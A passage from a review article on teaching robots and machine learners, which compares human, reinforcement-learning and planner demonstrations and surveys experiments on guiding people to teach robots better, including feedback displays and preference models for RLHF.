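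The specialists' demonstrations could be better because they visit more useful positions or contain better actions. To separate these explanations, Xu and colleagues kept the positions from human demonstrations of an insertion task and replaced each action with the one the specialist would have taken there. This closed most of the gap, so the actions mattered more. Near the opening, most human actions were small movements only slightly biased towards it, while the specialist's actions pointed clearly towards it.

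The specialist also based its actions on images from the same wrist camera that the general-purpose models used, along with readings of position, speed and force. A human operator can see the whole scene, so some human actions may have depended on things the learner couldn't observe.

Optimising for speed can make a policy harder to copy. The specialist released objects as soon as they cleared the edge of the bowl. OpenVLA copied this timing imprecisely and sometimes dropped objects too early, so they bounced out.

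#### Comparisons since 2024

Later studies partly confirm these results. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a robot model fine-tuned on data from reinforcement learning did better than one fine-tuned on human data at picking up cubes in cluttered scenes not included in training.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Human Demonstrations*, compared three sources on 130 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task from each. One reinforcement learner used a standard policy. The other used a diffusion policy, which starts with a random sequence of movements and refines it in several steps, and tends to produce smoother motion. The success rates of the robot model trained on each source were:

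| Group of tasks | Human | Standard reinforcement learning | Diffusion reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different layouts (10 tasks) | 73.4% | 80.4% | 83.4% |
| Different objects (10) | 92.0% | 61.8% | 99.0% |
| Different goals (10) | 83.2% | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| Long tasks (10) | 66.0% | 47.0% | 63.0% |
| Varied scenes (90) | 68.6% | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Average of the five groups | 76.6% | 69.3% | 81.9% |

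The paper concludes from the averages in the last row that standard reinforcement learning produces worse data than people do. But those averages give the 90 varied scenes the same weight as each group of ten. If every task counts equally, the averages are 71.7% for human data, 72.8% for the standard learner's data and 81.0% for the diffusion learner's, which puts the standard learner slightly ahead of people. The diffusion learner's data have the highest average either way, although human data remain best for long tasks.

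Yang and colleagues also counted pauses, meaning steps in which the arm hardly moved and the gripper didn't change. In 4,500 demonstrations, they found 3,007 pauses by people and none by either reinforcement learner. The standard learner's data were still much worse than the human data in two of the five groups, so removing pauses is not enough to make good training data. The standard learner's movements were jerky, while the diffusion learner's were smooth and consistent.

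All of these machine teachers had some human help. The specialists in *RLDG* each started with 20 human demonstrations, and a person could intervene during their training. The diffusion learner also began by copying a few human demonstrations.

### When successful demonstrations teach almost nothing

The strongest evidence for human demonstrations comes from a machine teacher that does not learn by trial and error. A task and motion planner works out the order of actions and the arm's exact path from the positions and shapes of the objects. Sahoo, Huang and Silver (2026), in *DATAFARM*, used one to demonstrate three tabletop tasks, such as arranging three toys on a plate without collisions. They fine-tuned a version of π0.5 on 20 successful demonstrations of each task, then tested it 20 times per task:

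| Demonstrations used for fine-tuning | Successes in 60 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Planner | 5 |
| Human operators | 37 |
| Planner, adjusted to resemble human data | 34 |
| Same, but without adjusted arm postures | 14 |
| Same, but without adjusted movement style | 9 |
| Same, but without adjusted timing | 0 |

The planner solved every task it demonstrated, yet the model learned almost nothing from it. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier training, which included a large set of movements by human operators. The planner's solutions were correct but moved the arm in ways that were rare or absent in that training.

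Their method, DATAFARM, uses the earlier human data to learn which postures, movements and speeds are typical. The planner then favors similar solutions, as long as they still complete the task. The human data don't have to contain the new tasks. With these adjustments, the planner's demonstrations were almost as useful as people's. The difference of three successes is too small to show which source is better, especially since the researchers trained only one model on each set of demonstrations.

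This seems to conflict with *RLDG*, because OpenVLA had also learned from earlier robot demonstrations and still benefited from machine data. One possible reason is that the specialists started from human demonstrations and kept some of the human style, but neither paper tests this. The results do show that a demonstration's value depends on what the learner already knows, just as a lesson that is optimal for one learner can mislead another.

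### Which human demonstrations to keep

If people's demonstrations vary in quality, a designer could discard the worst ones. The robomimic data suggest that this helps some learners and harms others. For the nut, Mandlekar and colleagues started with 100 demonstrations by the two best operators and added 100 by the two least experienced:

| Learner | Best operators only | Best and least experienced |
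|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 59% | 47% |
| Cloning with memory | 66% | 73% |

The learner with memory benefited from the extra examples despite their lower quality. Additional good examples would have helped it more, since 200 demonstrations by a single expert brought it to 84%.

A demonstration can also be skilful but impossible for the robot to copy. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, had people demonstrate with a handheld gripper, which they could move faster than a robot arm can. A model of the robot predicts where its own gripper would end up if it tried to follow each movement. For each of six measurements of position and orientation, the method calculates

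feasibility = exp(−prediction error / σ)

where σ sets how strict the test is, and takes the average. If σ is 1 cm, an error of 1 cm in one position gives a feasibility of 0.37 for that measurement, and an error of 3 cm gives 0.05. Movements with low feasibility then have less influence on the learned policy.

In a test with 15 participants and two tasks, this improved performance more than threefold compared with learning without feasibility feedback. The participants also saw the feedback as colours on a screen and felt it as vibrations in the handle, so part of the gain probably comes from better demonstrations rather than from giving bad ones less weight.

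### A spring in the elbow

Designers can also make the demonstrations more consistent from the start. Many operators control a robot with a leader arm, a small copy of the robot's arm whose joint angles the robot follows. An arm with seven joints can hold its hand in the same position with the elbow raised or lowered. Operators have no reason to keep the elbow in one place, so it drifts, and the robot gets different joint angles for the same hand movement.

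Ichiwara, Kaida and Ishida (2026), in *Hardware-as-Regularization*, fitted each joint of a leader arm with a 3D-printed spring that pulls it towards a neutral angle. They found that this makes demonstrations much more consistent. They assume that operators unconsciously choose the posture that takes the least effort, which means minimising

½ × stiffness × (joint angle − neutral angle)²

summed over the joints, while keeping the hand where the task requires it. If one suitable posture bends a joint 20° from neutral and another bends it 60°, the second stores nine times as much energy in that spring. The formula has the same form as the penalty in ridge regression, with the stiffness of the spring as the penalty weight.

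Five people, one expert and four novices, tested the arm by reaching for targets in a simulator. The average variation in their joint angles was 20.1° without springs and 5.2° with them. The expert then gave 60 demonstrations of picking and placing an object and 80 of stacking blocks with each type of arm:

| Leader arm | Pick and place | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| No springs | 16 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
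| Motors that imitate springs | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Real springs | 29 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

The demonstrations without springs were just as smooth, so jerky movements don't explain the difference. Ichiwara and colleagues attribute it to the inconsistent joint angles. The expert used the arm without springs last, so practice should have favoured it. But all the training data came from this one person, who had to use the arm one-handed, although operators often use their other hand to support an arm without springs. The results don't show how much the springs would help a robot learn from novices.

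### Demonstrating by hand

People who have never controlled a robot may find any leader arm or joystick difficult. With Akash, Nag and colleagues' *Hand2Robot* (2026), they do the task with their own hands while wearing a phone on a headband. The system then turns the recording into robot data:

1. It reconstructs the hand's position in three dimensions and recognises which of six types of grasp the person is using.
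2. It works out where a gripper with two jaws would have to hold the object, using a different rule for each type of grasp.
3. It removes irrelevant movements, such as those before the person reaches for the object.
4. It replays the task with a virtual robot in a scanned copy of the room, to produce the images that the robot's cameras would have recorded.

Three adults aged 28 to 85 each demonstrated putting a cube into a bowl 20 times with each of three methods. Policies trained on demonstrations given by hand succeeded in 86.7% of attempts, compared with 45.6% for a SpaceMouse (a knob that the user pushes and twists) and 12.2% for virtual-reality controllers. Demonstrating by hand gave the best result for all three people.

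Akash and colleagues acknowledge that everyone used the methods in the same order and demonstrated with their own hands last, after they had practised the task. The system also added 80 versions of the recordings each person made with their hands, with different camera angles and lighting. Part of the advantage may therefore come from this processing rather than from how people demonstrated.

Another three people, aged 55 to 87, taught robots to pick up and place a tomato, two of them in a laboratory furnished as a home and one in a real kitchen. Armbands measured their muscle activity to estimate how firmly they gripped, which a camera can't show. Adding this information improved the policies in all five combinations of person and robot. Six participants in total are too few to show how well older people in general can teach robots this way.

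Recordings of hands can also supplement robot demonstrations. In Liu, Shin and colleagues' *ImMimic* (2025), a robot with a two-fingered gripper placed a cube correctly in four of ten attempts after training on five robot demonstrations. Simply adding 100 videos of human hands made no difference. When the researchers matched each moment in the videos to a similar moment in the robot demonstrations and blended the two, the robot succeeded every time.

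### What each source can teach

A trained policy can demonstrate only what it has learned, and it needs a reward to learn. For most tasks, *RLDG* used collected examples of success and failure to train a program that recognised success. Each specialist policy then practised on the robot for one to three hours. Practice in a simulator is easier to run but takes more attempts. The reinforcement learner in robomimic took 7.2 million steps to learn to move a can, and it could not solve the three harder simulated tasks. People could demonstrate all three, including one in which two arms pass a hammer between them. Similarly, the planner in *DATAFARM* cannot fold cloth, while π0.5 could already do so before the new fine-tuning.

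Reinforcement learning is most useful for tasks that require precision and where success is easy to recognise, as with the connectors. However, the specialist policies it produces are narrow. When Xu and colleagues changed the object and the table surface in the pick-and-place task, the specialist's successes fell from 20 out of 20 to one. OpenVLA, fine-tuned on that specialist's demonstrations, still succeeded ten times, so the specialist was more useful for training another policy than for controlling the robot itself.

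A designer can also split a task between the two kinds of teacher. For an assembly task, Xu and colleagues used human demonstrations for picking up the part and demonstrations from a specialist policy for inserting it. OpenVLA then completed the assembly in all 20 attempts, compared with 12 when people had demonstrated both steps.

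## Can people be guided to teach machines better?

Springs in a leader arm improve demonstrations even if the operator doesn't know why, but designers can also tell people directly what helps the learner. Cakmak and Thomaz use the term "teaching guidance" for instructions that are written for one kind of learner and apply to any concept a person wants to teach it. In 2010, some of Simon's teachers received a recipe that improved their positive examples but not their negative ones. In 2014, Cakmak and Thomaz tested guidance in four online experiments with 280 people.

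### Step-by-step instructions

In the first experiment, 160 people taught a virtual robot to recognise a type of face. Each face had 8 or 16 features, each with two possible values. An "angry face", for example, needed brows with raised outer ends and a downturned mouth, and the other features didn't matter. The optimal lesson for a concept with two relevant features has four examples. The hardest concept had eight relevant features and needed ten examples.

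Half of the participants received the optimal recipe as steps. They were to show two angry faces that differed in every irrelevant property, then change one relevant property at a time, restoring each before changing the next.

The others received no advice but could earn a bonus for training the best robot with the fewest examples. The robot answered a test question only if all its remaining hypotheses agreed, and otherwise said "Not sure", so its accuracy started at zero.

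| | No guidance | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the concept exactly | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Gave an optimal lesson | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Robot's mean accuracy after the optimal number of examples | 0.39 | 0.82 |

People with guidance also finished sooner. Many of the others spent time testing the robot and gave an example whenever it was unsure.

Only 17 people followed the steps perfectly, but 57 said they had no problems with them, so at least 40 made mistakes without noticing. Those who reported trouble all mentioned the negative examples, which required them to restore the property they had just changed and remember which properties they had already tested. Cakmak and Thomaz attribute the mistakes to limited memory and attention, and suggest an interface that stores earlier examples.

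### A rule of thumb

There is no known method for designing an optimal lesson for most learners, so the second experiment tested a simpler rule. Forty people taught with the 16-feature faces and were told to make the angry faces as different from each other as possible and the other faces almost angry.

These teachers did better than people without guidance but worse than those given the steps. The rule describes every example in an optimal lesson, but not how many to give or in what order. If eight features matter, the robot needs a different near miss for each one, but a teacher could follow the rule by changing the mouth eight times. Participants asked how many faces they should show and when the task ended. For the concept with eight relevant features, these teachers took slightly longer than people with no guidance.

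The rule was more useful for learners without a step-by-step teaching procedure. In the third experiment, 40 people taught a robot to tell polar bears from other animals by choosing from 50 photographs. The robot gave each new picture the label of the one it had seen with the most similar colours. Half of the participants received advice to choose varied pictures that were easy to confuse with the other category. They showed more animals in snow, and after five examples their robots were almost perfect and significantly more accurate than the others. By the end of the lesson, both groups had labelled enough pictures for their robots to be nearly perfect.

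The guided teachers also often chose a particular picture of a panda. Pandas look like polar bears to people, but this picture was not a borderline case for a robot that compared colours. People still added a feature of their own, even though the instructions had explained which features the robot used.

In the fourth experiment, another 40 people drew Greek letters with a mouse to teach a program to recognise alpha. The guided group drew near misses, such as shapes that lacked one essential part of an alpha. Cakmak and Thomaz tested the programs on letters drawn by 20 other people. Guidance significantly improved the programs' final accuracy, and guided lessons took less time on average.

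### Choosing where a demonstration starts

Someone who demonstrates a route needs different advice, which *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) derived from an algorithm for choosing demonstrations, a slower forerunner of SCOT. The algorithm tends to start routes where two options are almost equally good, because a choice between close alternatives reveals the most about the reward.

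They then tested 80 people on four navigation tasks. Participants clicked on a starting square and the program drew the best path from there, so only the choice of start could go wrong. Half of them received the advice to show every type of terrain and to start where the alternative paths were also good. The table shows how many people gave an optimal lesson and what share of the possible reward weights still fitted the average lesson:

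| Task | Optimal lessons, no guidance | Optimal lessons, guidance | Weights left, no guidance | Weights left, guidance | Weights left, optimal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two equal treasures | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| One treasure worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

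Guidance raised the number of optimal teachers from 5 of 40 to 17 of 40, but even the guided lessons left far more uncertainty than necessary. Some people assumed the longest path was the most informative, or started right next to the goal. With only ten people per group, the difference in uncertainty between guided and unguided lessons was significant for just one task. According to the reported test results, this was the task where dark terrain carried a penalty, but in the paper's text it is the task with equal treasures.

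### Showing teachers what the robot has learned

Advice given in advance can't take account of how a lesson is going. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, developed two measures of teaching that can be updated after every demonstration:

efficacy = situations the robot handles correctly / situations it should handle

efficiency = efficacy / number of demonstrations

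If a robot can pick up 60 of 100 plants after five demonstrations, its teacher has an efficacy of 60% and an efficiency of 12% per demonstration. Teachers give redundant demonstrations when they underestimate what the robot has learned, and stop too early when they overestimate it.

In one experiment, 30 novices guided a small robot arm through a maze. With no feedback, their median efficiency was 7.6%. It rose to 13.4% when they could see a map of the paths the robot would take from 140 starting points, with successful paths in green and failures in red. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made no significant difference. Sena and Howard call the effect of the map an improvement of about 180%, but 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6, an increase of 76%. Everyone taught under all three conditions, and they don't mention varying the order, so practice may explain part of the gain.

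The map helped more than the preview of a virtual dog's preferences, which had no significant effect on how often people trained the dog successfully. This may be because the map showed behaviour and pointed directly to where the robot needed another demonstration.

A full map is impractical when a robot takes about 25 seconds to perform the task once. In a second experiment, 36 people from a plant nursery taught a robot arm to remove plants from a tray of 100. Each person taught three sessions of up to 15 minutes. Nine people taught under each condition, and the last two columns are totals for each group:

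| What the teacher saw the robot do during the lesson | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations that added little or nothing | Plants the robot had not learned to pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Repeat the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Pick plants chosen by the teacher | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Pick the four corner plants and the centre one | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Teachers evidently needed to see how the robot handled new plants, and they weren't good at choosing informative tests themselves. A replay did help teachers notice their own mistakes, and those who saw one never demonstrated on the wrong plant.

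But the five test plants also left the robots with the most to learn. Watching all five takes about two minutes, so a 15-minute session allows at most seven demonstrations. The efficiency measure does not show this drawback because it favours short lessons. One demonstration that covers 30% of the plants has an efficiency of 30%, while four that cover 90% have an efficiency of 22.5%.

### Does the skill last without guidance?

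If people need constant guidance to teach well, a designer must build it into every lesson. Training is more useful if people keep teaching well after the guidance ends and can apply what they learned to new tasks.

Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, tested this with a simulated pendulum. The teacher picked two states, each a combination of position and speed, and a program supplied the correct force for each, with some random error. The learner represents each state as an arrow, and the teacher's score is

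score = 100 × |sin(angle between the two arrows)|

Arrows at right angles score 100, and arrows 10° apart score 17. At 10°, the two states are so similar that a small error in the forces can greatly distort the learned skill.

Half of the 32 participants saw this score while they taught one skill. Their scores rose by 39 points on average, while the other group's fell by four. When the first group later taught the same skill without seeing the score, they were only three points above where they had started. Yet on a second skill, for which they had never seen a score, they improved by 35 points.

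Aoyama and Howard conclude that the training carried over to a new skill even though people retained little of it for the old one. This is hard to explain. The formula doesn't depend on the skill, so the best pairs of states are the same for both, and anyone who had learned to choose them should have done well on both. With 16 people in each group, chance may have played a part.

*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) gives clearer evidence that the skill lasts. The program chose the states, and people chose the direction and size of each movement or force. After each demonstration, half of the participants saw an arrow showing the correct action next to their own. They practised this way for eight rounds.

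In a simulation with 32 people, the error in the robot's learned skill was 69% lower in the last guided round than at the start. Without the arrows, it was still 51% lower, and it was 50% lower for a second skill that people had taught without any guidance. With a real robot arm and 32 new participants, the error fell by 88% with guidance and by 77% for the second skill, and the gain on the trained skill again lasted without the arrows. People who never saw the arrows tended to choose actions that pointed towards the target but were far too large. They varied the direction but failed to adjust the size.

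These tests took place in the same session as the training, and both skills involved moving the arm to a target. The arrows also require a program that can already determine the correct action, so the training is worthwhile only if people can use it to teach skills that nobody has programmed.

*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports a much longer test, with 20 novices. The study judged demonstrations by how well a robot performed after learning from them, then turned the results into augmented-reality guidance, which overlays images on what the trainee sees. Once the guidance was gone, robots taught by trained people still succeeded more often than those taught by untrained people, by an average of 63 percentage points at moving blocks and 55 points at a longer task. Two months later, without a refresher, the trained group still had an advantage on new tasks, of 24 points at avoiding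 obstacles and 39 points at handling unfamiliar fruit.

### Comparing what people mean with what they teach

A teacher can succeed by accident and draw the wrong lesson from it. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, designed feedback to prevent this. Their virtual robot had to learn the rules of a sudoku-like puzzle played with tokens of different colours, shapes and sizes. In each round, the teacher showed it three tokens. It learned the concept "blue" from three blue tokens, and "unique colours" from tokens of three different colours.

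The teacher also described the intention behind each set of tokens in up to ten words, which the robot never saw. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, picked out the key terms and matched them to a list of concepts the robot could learn. The mental model mismatch score for the round is

mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended / all concepts learned in this round)

If the robot learns nothing, the score is 1. The feedback uses the average over all the rounds so far. If someone wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens, the robot learns "small". The mismatch is 1 and the feedback is negative, whereas feedback based only on performance would be positive because the robot learned something.

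One of the paper's examples doesn't fit the formula. A teacher intends to teach unique shapes and unique colours, but the robot learns only unique colours. The formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match, but Richter and colleagues give a score of 0.5. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would produce their result.

They tested the method with 150 people, 50 in each condition, who had up to 25 rounds to teach 13 concepts:

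| Feedback | Concepts taught | "I have a correct mental model" (1 to 5) | "I was frustrated" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch score | 10.5 | 2.06 | 4.56 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 9.5 | 2.24 | 4.28 |
| None | 8.9 | 2.28 | 4.48 |

The mismatch score clearly helped compared with no feedback. Its advantage over performance feedback was only just significant in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. People who received the score didn't feel they understood the robot any better. Richter and colleagues suggest that it may have helped simply by not rewarding accidental successes, since such rewards could encourage people to continue with a mistaken strategy.

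### Training people to fit the learner's model

Guidance can also change how people compare behaviours. Most reward learners assume that people prefer the behaviour with the higher summed reward, although a model based on regret often fits people's choices better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit whichever preference model the learner assumes, without changing what they want.

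Participants compared short drives in a delivery game in which each move loses 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. Suppose one drive goes three steps away from the destination and collects a coin, while another goes three steps towards the destination. The first has the higher summed reward, −2 compared with −3, but it ends six steps further from the destination. Its regret is therefore 5, compared with zero for the second.

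The researchers tried three interventions. They showed people the sum or regret of each drive, trained them to calculate it, or changed only the question they asked. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for sums and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Showing the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward.

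| Intervention | Model people should follow | Did answers fit it significantly better? | Did the learner infer better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Sum | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Sum | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Sum | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
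| Changing the question | Sum | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | No | Yes |

The last column is based on a visual comparison of learning curves. Each group had about 40 people in the experiment where the numbers were visible, but only nine or ten in the other experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game exhausted people. Those trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained in sums.

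A question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge each drive by where it actually ended up, luck included. Instead, it significantly shifted their answers towards regret, which depends only on the decisions. A learner that assumed the question had worked as intended could mistake a lucky outcome for a good decision, or the reverse.

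These experiments can't show whether training people distorts their own values, because the game gave participants a reward function. Someone judging a real robot isn't given one. If training taught that person to ignore something they cared about, their answers might fit the learner's model better but still lead it to learn a worse reward function.

### Changing the learner instead

Guidance takes effort to follow. Takahashi and colleagues found that vibrations in the handle stopped people from moving too fast for the robot when tracing a circle, but also increased their effort and frustration. A visual display was easier to use for inserting a peg. In an earlier study of visual feedback, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025), people adjusted to the display and made movements that were easier for the robot to copy.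 They had slightly more to think about, but also felt a greater sense of accomplishment.

Guidance also has to suit the learner. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' study of novices, the best hand display for one type of policy was the worst for another. If developers replace the learner, they may have to retrain its teachers.

A learner that adapts to people avoids some of these problems. In the earlier experiment, where the learner asked its own questions after two positive examples, all ten teachers succeeded, compared with 41 of the 80 who received the full steps for faces. The comparison is rough because the concepts differed, but Cakmak and Thomaz also recommend this combination in their 2014 paper.

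Designers can also filter the demonstrations people provide. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a test in which people without robotics expertise, including older adults, taught a robot to open a microwave. Fine-tuning π0.5 on the best 60% of each person's demonstrations consistently worked better than using them all. Filtering doesn't require training the teachers, but it discards 40% of their demonstrations and can't add missing ones.

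The preference experiments allow a direct comparison between training people and changing the learner's model. In the different game, untrained people's answers fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted the summed-reward model, so a designer could have achieved a closer match by changing the model instead of training people. However, a learner that uses regret has to re-estimate the best possible behaviour each time it revises the reward, which takes more computation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that even a perfect model of people might be too slow for a learner to use, and that it could then make sense to train people to follow a simpler one.
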